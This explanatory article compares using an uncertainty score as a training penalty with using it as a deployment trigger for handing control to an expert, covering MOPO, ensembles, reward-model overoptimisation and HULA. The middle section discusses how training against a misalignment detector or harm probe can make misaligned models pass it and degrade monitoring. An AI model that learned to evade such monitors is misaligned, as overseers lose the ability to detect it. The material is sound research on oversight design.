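# Uncertainty as a training penalty and uncertainty as a deployment hand-over trigger

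## Two uses of one uncertainty score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding it for good results. Many such systems can also estimate their uncertainty about a situation, and engineers use that estimate in two ways. They can subtract it from the reward during training, so that the system learns to avoid unfamiliar situations. Or they can use it only during deployment, so that the system hands the decision to a person or a safer controller whenever the estimate is high. The training penalty is common when a system learns only from recorded data, while the hand-over suits robots with a human operator on call.

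### Policies, rewards and learned models

A policy is the learned rule that maps a situation s to an action a. After each action the system receives a reward r(s,a), a number that measures how good the action was in that situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards still to come, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward for every step of delay:

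Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86 now, and one 17 steps away counts for 0.84. An agent can learn foresight from the return because a bad result ten steps ahead lowers the value of the action that leads towards it.

Training often cannot happen in the real environment, because crashes cost money and no panel of people can grade every answer a language model produces during training. Designers therefore fit a learned model to the data they have and train the policy against that. The learned model may be a dynamics model, which predicts what happens next, or a reward model, which predicts the grade a human judge would give. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes the danger for offline reinforcement learning, where the system has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot interact with the world again. The dynamics model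 gets worse with distance from its data, the optimiser may exploit the regions where it is wrong, and no new data will arrive to correct it. The policy can then earn reward in the model for a shortcut that does not exist in the real environment. Designers want an uncertainty score mainly to catch cases like this.

### What the score measures

Aleatoric uncertainty would remain however much data anyone collected. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) uses a slippery grid on which a simulated robot moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. Even a robot with a perfect map would still slip. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when the robot has never visited the far corner of the grid, and more data would reduce it.

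Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on where the new data comes from, and gives a counterexample to the usual definition. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails. Every training example comes from place 0, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the hidden coin. At place 1, the label is the hidden coin's result, so predicting it involves one bit of uncertainty. A million more examples from place 0 would not reduce that uncertainty, but one example from place 1 would remove it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends replacing the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with an account that starts from the decision being made and its losses. The older terms still work for comparing penalties with hand-overs, as long as "more data" means data from the situations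 that the policy will meet.

An uncertainty score u(s,a) is a number that should be high when the system has learned little about taking action a in situation s. Designers usually train an ensemble, several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights, and use the spread of their predictions as the score. The predictions tend to be similar where the networks had training data and to diverge where they had none. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes the standard deviation of ensemble predictions as the typical basis for a penalty. A single network can also supply a score if the designer measures how far a new input lies from the training data. Raw distance between two camera images means little, so the designer needs a more informative measure. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics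 for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives one from a learned forward model, a network that predicts the next state.

Evidence on how well these scores follow the actual error is mixed. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties with the true error of the dynamics model on a simulated hopping robot, and the ensemble variance followed the error most closely. Young proves, however, that in one idealised training regime the ensemble members converge on the same prediction, so their disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. In another, where each network fits a fixed dataset exactly, the disagreement is leftover noise from the random starting weights, and its scale depends on a training setting. Practice probably lies somewhere between these two regimes, and the hopping-robot result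 suggests that real ensembles often carry useful information. But an ensemble can still have blind spots, which are regions where the learned model is badly wrong and the score is low.

### The two formulas

To use the score as an uncertainty penalty, the designer replaces the reward with

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

and trains the policy on r̃. The weight λ sets how much extra reward must be on offer before the policy accepts one more unit of uncertainty. MOPO, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, is a well-known example.

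To use the score as a gate, the designer trains the policy on r alone and adds a rule at deployment:

if u(s,a) ≥ τ, the expert acts; otherwise the policy acts.

Here a is the action the policy proposes, and τ is a threshold the designer calibrates. The expert is the person or more trusted system that takes over, and the transfer of control is called a hand-over, or deference. The robot in Singi and colleagues' work follows a rule of this form and is trained without the expert. Its score is the variance of the return, which rises with randomness in the environment, such as a slippery floor, as well as with the robot's ignorance.

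Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by a familiar corridor, with a reward of 7 and an uncertainty score of 0.5, or across a yard that isn't in its data, with a predicted reward of 10 and a score of 4. With λ = 1, the penalised values are 6.5 and 6, so the robot learns to take the corridor. With λ = 0.5, they are 6.75 and 8, so it learns to take the yard. A robot with a gate at τ = 3 learns from the raw reward, so it always heads for the yard. The gate fires at the entrance, and an operator decides. If the yard's score is mistakenly 0.2, both the penalised robot and the gated robot cross the yard with no operator involved.

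With a gate in place, every decision ends in one of four ways.

| | Policy's action would be acceptable | Policy's action would be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gate stays closed, policy acts | Sound autonomous action | Silent failure |
| Gate fires, expert acts | Needless hand-over | Needed hand-over |

Singi and colleagues note that too few requests for help lead to mistakes and too many overload the expert. Changing τ reduces one of these errors but increases the other. At a very high threshold the robot never calls, and at a very low one it calls in every state. Adjusting the threshold works only for failures that score higher than ordinary cases. In a blind spot, a harmful action can score lower than many safe ones, and a threshold low enough to catch it would hand over nearly everything. The table also depends on the expert being competent, which Singi and colleagues explicitly assume.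 A needed hand-over may still end badly if the operator is distracted.

### How exposed the score is

In the yard example the score was wrong by chance, but training can make such errors recur. A penalised policy tries many behaviours and drifts towards those with a high r − λu. Some of these are safe and well understood, while others fall where the score misses the danger, and the formula does not distinguish between them. Selection pressure is the degree to which a search or training process favours behaviour because it scores well on a given measure. The optimiser does not need any information about the measure's flaws to exploit them. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that preferring whatever scores well can be enough to concentrate a system on the scorer's mistakes.

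Errors in a measure can be exploited when they are uneven. Wahi observes that a measure with the same error everywhere still ranks all outputs correctly, so selection cannot exploit it. Similarly, an uncertainty score that is two units too low everywhere is harmless as a penalty, at least over episodes of fixed length, and lowering a gate's threshold corrects for it.

A designer can place the same score under very different amounts of pressure. From least exposed to most:

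1. The score acts only at deployment. Training never consults it, so training cannot favour a policy for scoring well on it.
2. The designer uses the score to set thresholds or to choose between finished policies, for instance by discarding any policy that scores high too often on test cases.
3. The gate is active in training. The reward need not contain u, but each hand-over changes what the policy gets to try and what it earns, so the policy can adapt to where the gate fires.
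4. The score is part of the reward, as in r − λu. Updates now favour low scores directly, although the learning algorithm sees only the score's value and must find lower values by trial.
5. Training passes gradients through the score. A gradient gives the effect of a small change in each network parameter on the score, so the algorithm can step straight in the direction that lowers it.

Using a test to choose between finished policies undermines the test less than training against it does. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an example with a test for misaligned models, which are roughly models with aims their makers did not intend. Suppose 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The designer trains a model, discards it if it fails, and tries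 again. Out of 100 attempts, 9 produce an aligned model that passes and 9 produce a misaligned model that passes, so a passing model has a 50% probability of being aligned. Now suppose the designer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. The post estimates that the probability that a passing model is aligned then stays near 10%, because training makes the failing models pass without making them aligned. The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, while the post acknowledges that the 10% figure is a judgement about how training behaves.

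The same arithmetic would apply to a cap on uncertainty, but it assumes generous numbers and independent attempts. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, a model that passes is aligned about 2% of the time. One commenter added that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, which leaves less to gain from retrying. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, disputes the general lesson and argues that some measures do more good when used in training than when kept out of it.

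The outcome also depends on whether the designer takes the first candidate that passes or the highest-scoring of many. Wahi computes an example with five possible outputs and a scorer that overrates two rare, poor ones. As the number of draws grows, the true reward of the top-scoring output first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the draws increase to 4,096. The generator never changes, so the decline comes entirely from selection.

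Experiments with probes offer only an analogy for the difference between putting an uncertainty score in the reward and training through its gradients. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, in this case to detect harmful answers from a language model rather than to measure uncertainty. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe used as a reward kept an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 in models that had no penalty for harm. Accuracy here is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Training through the probe's gradients harmed monitoring more. The loss acted at layer 19 of the network, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. However, with one version of the reward, models refused 14 to 20% of the safe prompts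 in a test set, compared with 2 to 10% after gradient training.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. The detector was repeatedly updated while the models were trained against it, and afterwards a fresh linear probe could still find the property in all three language models, with accuracy at most 0.03 lower than on the untouched model. A deployed gate with a fixed score is more like the original probe than a fresh one, so this result is reassuring only if designers are prepared to refit the gate's score.

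The list ranks exposure, not necessarily harm. Wahi gives a counterexample with three outputs, one of which the scorer overrates. A method that can move far from the starting behaviour, but only away from the overrated output, overestimates by at most 0.33, while one that can barely move, but moves towards that output, reaches 0.40. Distance is also a poor guide because it depends on the method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that, for a comparable amount of optimisation, reinforcement learning moves a language model much farther from its starting point than picking the best of several samples does. A light training penalty based on a good uncertainty score may well do less harm than a deployment gate based on a bad one.

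The gate also has a drawback. Because a penalty enters the return, a penalised robot can learn to turn off long before the yard and to prefer whole routes on which it will not need help. A robot with a gate learned from r alone, so it has no reason to avoid the yard and arrives there as often as maximising r requires. Its safety then depends on the gate firing at the entrance and on an operator answering. The penalty does teach the policy caution, but training optimises against the score on which that caution depends, and the gate puts far less of this pressure on the score. Which drawback is worse depends a good deal on how quickly a score degrades once it is part of the reward.

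## Putting the score in the reward

Yu and colleagues proved that if the uncertainty score u is large enough everywhere, a policy's return under the penalised reward r − λu is a lower bound on its return in the real environment. Training on r − λu then raises that lower bound. The condition is demanding, and practical estimators are not guaranteed to meet it, so the value of a penalty depends a lot on what happens when the score is too low in a few places.

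### The lower bound

For a policy π, let J(π) be its expected return in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the learned dynamics model. The designer wants a high J(π) but can only compute Ĵ(π). For simplicity, suppose the designer knows the reward function, so the two returns can differ only if the learned model mispredicts the next state.

To compare them, imagine running the policy in the learned model for the first k steps and in the real environment after that. With k = 0 the expected return is J(π), and as k grows it approaches Ĵ(π). Moving the switch one step later changes a single transition, because the learned model now picks a next state that the real environment picked before. Apart from discounting, the effect on the return is

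G(s,a) = average value of the next state under the learned model − average value of the real next state,

where a state's value is the true return the policy would go on to earn from it. Adding up the effects of all the moves gives

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ E[G(s,a)].

Here E is a discounted sum over the situations and actions that the policy meets inside the learned model, which the designer can simulate.

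Nobody can compute G directly, because it depends on true values. But G cannot be large where the learned model predicts the next state well. If d(s,a) is a distance between the predicted and the real distribution of next states, then |G(s,a)| ≤ c·d(s,a), where c limits how much can depend on landing in one state rather than another. When no reward exceeds r_max in size, no state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), and that number can serve as c. Now suppose the score is at least as large as the model's error, u(s,a) ≥ d(s,a), in every situation and for every action. Setting λ = γc gives

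J(π) ≥ E[r(s,a) − λu(s,a)].

The right-hand side is the return that the policy earns in the learned model under the penalised reward. Call it J̃(π).

This λ penalizes model error heavily. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, nearly the largest reward available in a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

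Their Theorem 4.4 turns the bound into a guarantee about the policy that comes out of training. Write ε(π) = E[u(s,a)] for the total discounted score that π accumulates, and π̂ for the policy with the highest penalised return. Then, for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π).

The argument is a chain of three inequalities:

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π).

The first inequality is the lower bound applied to the trained policy. The second holds because training chose π̂ to maximise penalised return. The third holds because the learned model's estimate of π's return is too low by at most λε(π), and the penalty subtracts another λε(π).

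So the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the score is low. The policy that produced the recordings should be one of these, since the learned model was trained on its data, so the trained policy should do at least about as well as that one. The trained policy can also match a much better policy if the model is accurate along that policy's path. When every good policy leads far from the data, 2λε(π) is large and the guarantee is vacuous. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes the same limit across the theory of offline learning, where caution protects against gaps in the data but any guarantee becomes vacuous if coverage is poor enough.

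### How a low score breaks the bound

The first inequality, J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂), needs the score to cover the model's error wherever the trained policy goes. Rewriting the penalised return helps to see what happens otherwise:

J̃(π) = J(π) + [γE[G(s,a)] − λε(π)].

The bracket is the amount by which the learned model overstates the policy's return, minus the penalty. If the score always bounds the error from above, the bracket is never positive. In a blind spot it can be positive, and then the penalised return is no longer a lower bound.

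A blind spot where the model's error happens to favour the policy raises the bracketed term. Training compares a vast number of policies and keeps the one with the highest total, so the proof tends to fail for the policy that the designer is about to deploy. A small blind spot would probably not matter for a policy chosen in advance.

Suppose a robot has four plans, each lasting a single step. The last three columns give the penalised reward for three values of λ.

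| Plan | Reward in the learned model | Score | True reward | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 25 | 0 | 5 | −95 | −195 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 14 | 3 | 14 | 11 | −1 | −13 |

With λ = 0, training picks B, which earns 30 in the learned model but nothing in reality. A small penalty rules B out because B's score is high. But training then picks C, which is also worthless, at both λ = 1 and λ = 5. C is a blind spot because the model overstates its reward by 18 while its score is only 2.

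With λ = 9, training finally selects A. The penalty on C is now 18, equal to the model's error, so the lower bound holds for all four plans. However, the same λ subtracts 27 from D, the best plan, whose reward the model predicted correctly. The theorem's guarantee is also very weak, since it only ensures that the chosen plan's true reward is at least −8, which is 10 − 2 × 9 × 1 for plan A, while the actual reward is 10.

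No value of λ makes training pick D, since C has both a higher predicted reward and a lower score. If C's score were 18 instead of 2, D would win at λ = 1, with 11 against 9 for A. The failure comes entirely from C's wrong score, and raising λ to compensate also penalises every other plan.

A gate set at u = 5 would catch B but not C. A policy trained on r alone heads for B, the gate fires, and the expert can choose D instead. If B were unavailable, the policy would head for C. Because u is only 2 there, the gate would not fire and the policy would fail silently. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch C, but the gate would then fire on D too.

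### What the penalty improves

MOPO's practical score differs greatly from the one in the proof. Each network in the ensemble predicts the next state and a standard deviation, and the score is the largest of these standard deviations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. They suggest a larger λ if the score understates the error and a smaller one if it overstates it. Changing λ can correct a score that is off by the same factor everywhere, but not one that misses large errors in some states.

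Even so, the penalty usually helped. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the algorithm it builds on, which trains in the learned model without a penalty. They used twelve sets of recordings from simulated robots in the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO scored higher on eleven of the twelve and averaged 36.7, against 23.5 for MBPO. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. On recordings of a moderately skilled walking robot, for example, MOPO scored 17.8 with a standard deviation of 19.3, against 12.7 for MBPO.

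The exception was a hopping robot with recordings from a mixture of expert and weaker policies. MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while imitating the recordings scored 111.9. This result is awkward for MOPO, whose theory suggests it should at least roughly match the policy behind its data. The cause may have been the settings rather than the idea. In *Revisiting Design Choices*, Lu, Ball and colleagues later raised MOPO's score on this dataset to 105.8 with a λ of 39.08, although they also changed the number of networks and the length of the imagined episodes.

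Without a penalty, offline training can fail. In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, the recordings showed a simulated four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. MBPO, which has no penalty, had an average return of 13.6, far below the recordings' average of 866.7. MOPO, which adds the penalty, averaged 2,530.9, more than the best recording at 2,311.9. So besides keeping a policy close to its data, the penalty can make it safe enough for the policy to leave that data where the learned model still predicts well.

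Robots that walk give similar evidence. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside a learned model with five prediction heads, and subtracted the heads' disagreement from the reward. When they varied λ, they found failures on both sides of a fairly narrow range:

- With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the learned model but did badly on the real dynamics. The robot often collided with things or could not walk at all.
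- With λ = 1, reward in the learned model rose steadily, uncertainty stayed under control, and the robot walked.
- With λ at 2 or above, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements.

A factor of four in the penalty weight λ separates reckless policies from useless ones. A designer could not have told from the training curves whether the weight was too low or too high, because the weakly penalised policies looked good inside the learned model. Li and colleagues could pick λ = 1 because they could test the policies on the real dynamics, and they say the weight may need adjusting for each task.

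The penalty mattered less when the data covered the task well. In Li and colleagues' comparison of three simulated robots, unpenalised methods were competitive on an arm that reaches for targets but led to collisions and falls on the two walking robots. Li and colleagues also trained a policy from about an hour of recordings of the physical ANYmal and ran it on the robot. Those recordings came from an expert controller and contained no falls, so the learned model only had to be accurate in a narrow, well-behaved region, and the penalty lowered the policy's reward for leaving it.

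Offline training can also work without a penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained without one in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* and report results on a par with the leading cautious methods across 33 datasets. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains one policy across many plausible learned models. During deployment, the policy can use what has happened so far to infer which model fits. NEUBAY still uses an uncertainty score to cut imagined episodes short when the score gets too high.

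Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of a penalty with two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough λ, the policy plays the first machine forever, even if the second pays out far more often. An unpenalised policy that can adapt tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. This is worthwhile when a try costs one coin, but a robot that tries an unfamiliar staircase may fall and have no chance to adapt. Removing the penalty also required care with other design choices, since versions of NEUBAY with short imagined episodes failed by badly overestimating the value of their actions.

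### The right order on the wrong scale

A penalty trades uncertainty against reward, so the size of the score matters. A gate only needs the dangerous cases to score higher than the ordinary ones, with a threshold between the two groups. If all the scores are positive, squaring them would change what a penalised policy learns, but a gate would make the same decisions as long as the designer also squared the threshold.

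*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* contains something close to this experiment. It compares penalties that include the standard deviation and the variance of the ensemble's predictions. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so the two put situations in nearly the same order. On the hopping robot, their rank (Spearman's) correlations with the true error were 0.79 and 0.77, where 1 means two lists have the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Yet they behaved differently as penalties. The variance never did well on the hopping robot but produced large gains on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

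The best λ also varied widely. An automated search over twelve datasets chose values between 0.21 and 39.08. Some of that range comes from penalties that use different units, but λ still ranged from 0.99 to 37.28 among the datasets where the search chose the standard deviation as the penalty. One way to avoid tuning λ for each dataset is to fix a target for the penalty and let λ adjust during training. With a single target for all twelve datasets, this method averaged 49.0, 43% higher than MOPO's score.

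The same paper tested the scores as alarms, which is closer to how a gate would use them. The test used the policies that most exploited the learned model, chosen from those trained without a penalty, and checked whether the scores could identify steps with unusually large errors. For the largest 10% of errors, the standard deviation ranked a random bad step above a random ordinary one about 90% of the time. Its average precision was 0.55, so roughly speaking, a little over half of its alarms were correct, averaged over possible thresholds. For the largest 1% of errors, the ranking was slightly better, at 93%, but average precision fell to 0.25. When large errors are rare, a score that ranks steps well can still produce mostly false alarms, so the choice of threshold matters a good deal.

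The score can also become worse at ranking errors once a policy starts to exploit the learned model. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true error on recordings from other policies, but only 0.61 on episodes from the exploiting policies. On the hopping robot, the correlation stayed at 0.79. These policies never trained against the score, so the drop on HalfCheetah came only from their exploiting the model. Training a policy against the score might weaken the ranking further, but this experiment did not test that.

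Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured order and size separately for the ANYmal system, using the code and trained model that its developers released under the later name RWM-U. Over imagined episodes of 100 steps, the rank correlation between the heads' disagreement and the model's error was +0.90. Errors grow as an episode goes on, so a step count would also have ranked them fairly well, but disagreement ranked them better.

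The predicted spread was far too small. If errors follow a bell curve and the predicted spread is correct, 68% of errors should be no larger than one standard deviation. Over 100 steps, the actual share, which Singh calls one-sigma coverage, was 4.6%. The spread would have to be 31 times larger to reach 68%.

The 4.6% comes from comparing the spread with error accumulated over many steps, but MOPO's proof only needs the score to cover the error of a single step, at each state the policy visits. The first step, where nothing has accumulated, is therefore the fairer test of a penalty. Coverage there was 16%, and the spread was too small by a factor of 6.6. A larger λ can make up for a constant shortfall, but no single λ can match the accumulated error, because the shortfall grows from a factor of 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps.

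Singh traces the shortfall to several features of the design. The five heads share 89% of their parameters, so they can only disagree about what the shared part passes on to them. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to every head after each step, which stops their differences from building up. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

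A separate problem affects the standard deviation that each head predicts for its own prediction. The training loss in the released code is lowest when this standard deviation is zero, and in the released model it had shrunk until it was 1,827 times smaller than the error. The ANYmal penalty does not use this standard deviation, but MOPO's original score does, so using MOPO's formula with this model would subtract almost nothing from the reward.

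Singh trained no policy, so the study does not measure how much the wrong scale harms one. It also covers only one robot, one gait and one dataset, and nobody recorded whether the released model had trained on the same episodes. Li and colleagues got a robot to walk with λ = 1, so a penalty can evidently be useful at the wrong scale. Perhaps tuning λ corrects most of the shortfall in the states that matter. The evidence that disagreement ranks errors roughly correctly is much stronger than the evidence that it measures their size, which favours a gate. But a gate works only if the ranking holds in the situations the deployed policy reaches, and its designer needs cases from those situations to set the threshold.

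### Reward models that share errors

When designers train a language model on human preferences, the learned model is usually a reward model, and several reward models can supply an uncertainty score just as several dynamics models can. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether using several reward models this way prevents overoptimisation, in which a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of the human judge and trained groups of five much smaller reward models on its preferences. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

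They compared three ways to combine the scores R₁, …, R₅ for an answer:

- The mean rule uses the average score.
- The worst-case rule uses the lowest score.
- The variance-penalised rule uses the average minus λ times the variance, which is an uncertainty penalty in the sense of r − λu.

Suppose the five models score three answers as follows, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
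|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean rule ranks answer 1 above answer 2, while the two cautious rules rank answer 2 higher because one model gave answer 1 a low score. This helps if the low score is accurate. But if answer 3 is a poor answer that all five models overrate, it ranks first under every rule.

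Coste and colleagues first applied the rules to best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when some labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule did when labels were wrong.

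Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the language model it started as. A weight of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during training. When the data contained wrong labels, the variance among the reward models rose about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under the variance-penalised rule. Low variance alone is weak evidence that the penalty worked, because a policy can keep it low by giving good answers or by finding answers that every model overrates. But the stand-in judge also gave the penalised policies higher scores, so the penalty seems to have worked mostly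 as intended here. Unlike the ANYmal team, they found that most reasonable values of λ worked well.

However, their five models all started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data, differing only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) that reward models in an ensemble can share errors, which a policy can still exploit. Differences that exist before the models learn from preferences help more than differences introduced only at that stage.

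Afrin and Shihab work out why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error. Split each model's error on an answer into a part c that all J models share and a part uⱼ that is independent for each model (this uⱼ is not the uncertainty score). Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(uⱼ)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(uⱼ).

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. Suppose five models have Var(c) = 4 and Var(uⱼ) = 1. Their average error has a variance of 4.2, and their disagreement is 0.8. Five other models have no shared error and Var(uⱼ) = 5. Their disagreement is five times as large, at 4, but their average error has a variance of only 1. A penalty on disagreement would be larger for the second group, even though its average is more reliable. Adding more models to the first group would not help much, because the variance of their average error can never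 fall below 4.

Suppose every reward model adds 3 points for a confident tone, although confidence has no effect on the quality of an answer. The models would give the same scores if confident answers really were 3 points better. The designer can't distinguish these two cases by analyzing the scores, however carefully, and needs outside evidence, such as human grades or an exact check of a mathematical answer.

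In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four models provided about as much information as 1.5 independent models would. This may overstate how much the models' errors overlap, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all the other models share.

They also compared rules for combining five models on school-level mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. Choosing the best of 32 answers, the mean rule picked a correct one for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, and the worst-case and variance-penalised rules each did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The generator solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to detect a benefit. Choosing from 32 answers also applies much less selection pressure than choosing from 12,500, as in Coste and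 colleagues' experiment. A cautious rule may only become useful when there are enough answers to include some that a single model badly overrates.

A gate that relies on disagreement among the same reward models would also miss the errors they share, as would a rule that ends an imagined episode when the score is high. Refitting the estimators can help if the new data include outside evidence about the answers the policy now gives. The penalty adds a further problem, because training rewards the policy for moving towards answers on which the models share an error.

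## Using the score only to hand over control at deployment

To keep the uncertainty score out of training, the designer splits the work in two. The policy first learns the task, and the score decides only afterwards who acts. The steps usually go in this order:

1. Train the policy on r alone, with no expert to call and no reward for low uncertainty.
2. Fit the score. It can be a by-product of training, such as the policy's own action probabilities, or come from a separate ensemble that learns from the same data.
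3. Set the threshold on held-out data, which means recordings that neither the policy nor the score learned from.
4. Decide what happens when the gate fires. A person might supply one action or finish the whole task, a fallback controller might steer back to familiar ground, or the robot might simply stop. The designer also needs a rule for giving control back.
5. Deploy the policy with the score and the threshold fixed.

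A designer who finds at step 5 that the gate fires too often may be tempted to go back to step 1 and retrain until it fires less often. That would bring back some selection pressure.

### Return variance as the score

Singi and colleagues' method, HULA, gets its score cheaply from ordinary training. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in situation s. HULA also estimates M(s,a), the expected square of the return, and uses the variance as its score:

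Var(R) = M(s,a) − Q(s,a)².

The algorithm can learn M step by step, as it learns Q. The return from now on is the current reward plus the discounted return from the next step, R = r + γR′. Squaring both sides gives R² = r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′², and averaging over what might happen next gives

M = r² + 2γrQ′ + γ²M′,

where Q′ and M′ are the estimates for the next situation and the action the policy would choose there. After each step of experience, the algorithm moves its estimate of M a little towards the right-hand side.

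The equation in Singi and colleagues' paper omits the factor r from the middle term. Suppose a step gives the robot a reward of −1 (r = −1), there is no discounting, and the robot is then certain to earn 8. So Q′ = 8 and M′ = 64. The correct formula gives M = 1 − 16 + 64 = 49. Since Q = 7, the variance is 49 − 7² = 0, as it should be when the outcome is certain. The printed formula gives M = 81 and a variance of 32. The error may be only in the printed equation, because HULA's estimates were reasonably close to variances that Singi and colleagues measured by simulating the same policy many times. Six to eight of the ten states with the highest estimated variance, depending on the map, were also in the true top ten.

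At deployment, the robot hands control to the expert when the variance reaches a threshold ε. Singi and colleagues tested this on three grid maps. In the trap world, the robot must reach a goal past traps that end the episode. The shortcut world has a risky alley that leads to the goal faster. On both maps, the robot often slips but the expert never does. On the third map, the difficulty is instead that the robot sees only the 5×5 patch of cells around it, so different places can look identical, while the expert sees the whole map.

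Singi and colleagues compared HULA with an agent that could call the expert throughout training. For that agent, calling the expert was an extra action with a penalty per call. They varied the penalty to obtain agents that called more or less often, then compared average returns at equal numbers of calls, without applying the penalty at deployment.

In the trap world, the two methods did about equally well. In the shortcut world, the rival had the higher average return because it learned to head for the difficult cells, where it would call for help. HULA's policy was trained without help, so it took the longer route. On the partly visible map, HULA did better with budgets of more than two and up to eight calls, and the two were similar with larger budgets. The rival also needed about 70,000 expert calls to train each agent for the fully visible maps, while HULA needed none. If the expert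 were human, that difference would probably be reason enough to choose HULA. HULA was also easier to adjust, since changing ε requires no retraining. None of the penalties per call that Singi and colleagues tried produced a rival that could finish the shortcut world with two calls.

HULA's detour qualifies the earlier description of a gated robot that walks straight into danger. A policy trained on r alone learns to avoid hazards that reduced its reward during training, but nothing in that training teaches it to avoid hazards that were never included.

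The experiment does not show how HULA would compare with an uncertainty penalty, because the rival method was penalised for calls, not for uncertainty. Return variance also mixes the robot's ignorance with the randomness of the slippery floor. This is reasonable for finding the moments when help is most valuable, since an expert who never slips is very useful beside a trap. It is less suitable for recognising unfamiliar situations, because in a place that training never reached, Q and M are both guesses and M − Q² is not guaranteed to be large. The experiments on the two slippery maps could not reveal this problem, since each agent was tested on the same map it trained on.

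### Hand-over when the tasks change

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies gates under conditions that differ from training. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, pairs a novice policy that has mastered the training tasks with an expert that is good at the test tasks. The test tasks are larger mazes, harder levels of video games, or robot-arm tasks with unfamiliar objects. At every step a rule determines which of the two acts, including when the novice takes control back. The rule's designer has access to the novice and the training tasks, but not to the expert or the test tasks.

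Each step the expert takes incurs a penalty equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. With α = 1, a rule that always defers ends up with a total reward of about zero. Danesh and colleagues averaged performance over a range of α, so a rule had to do well under both small and large penalties.

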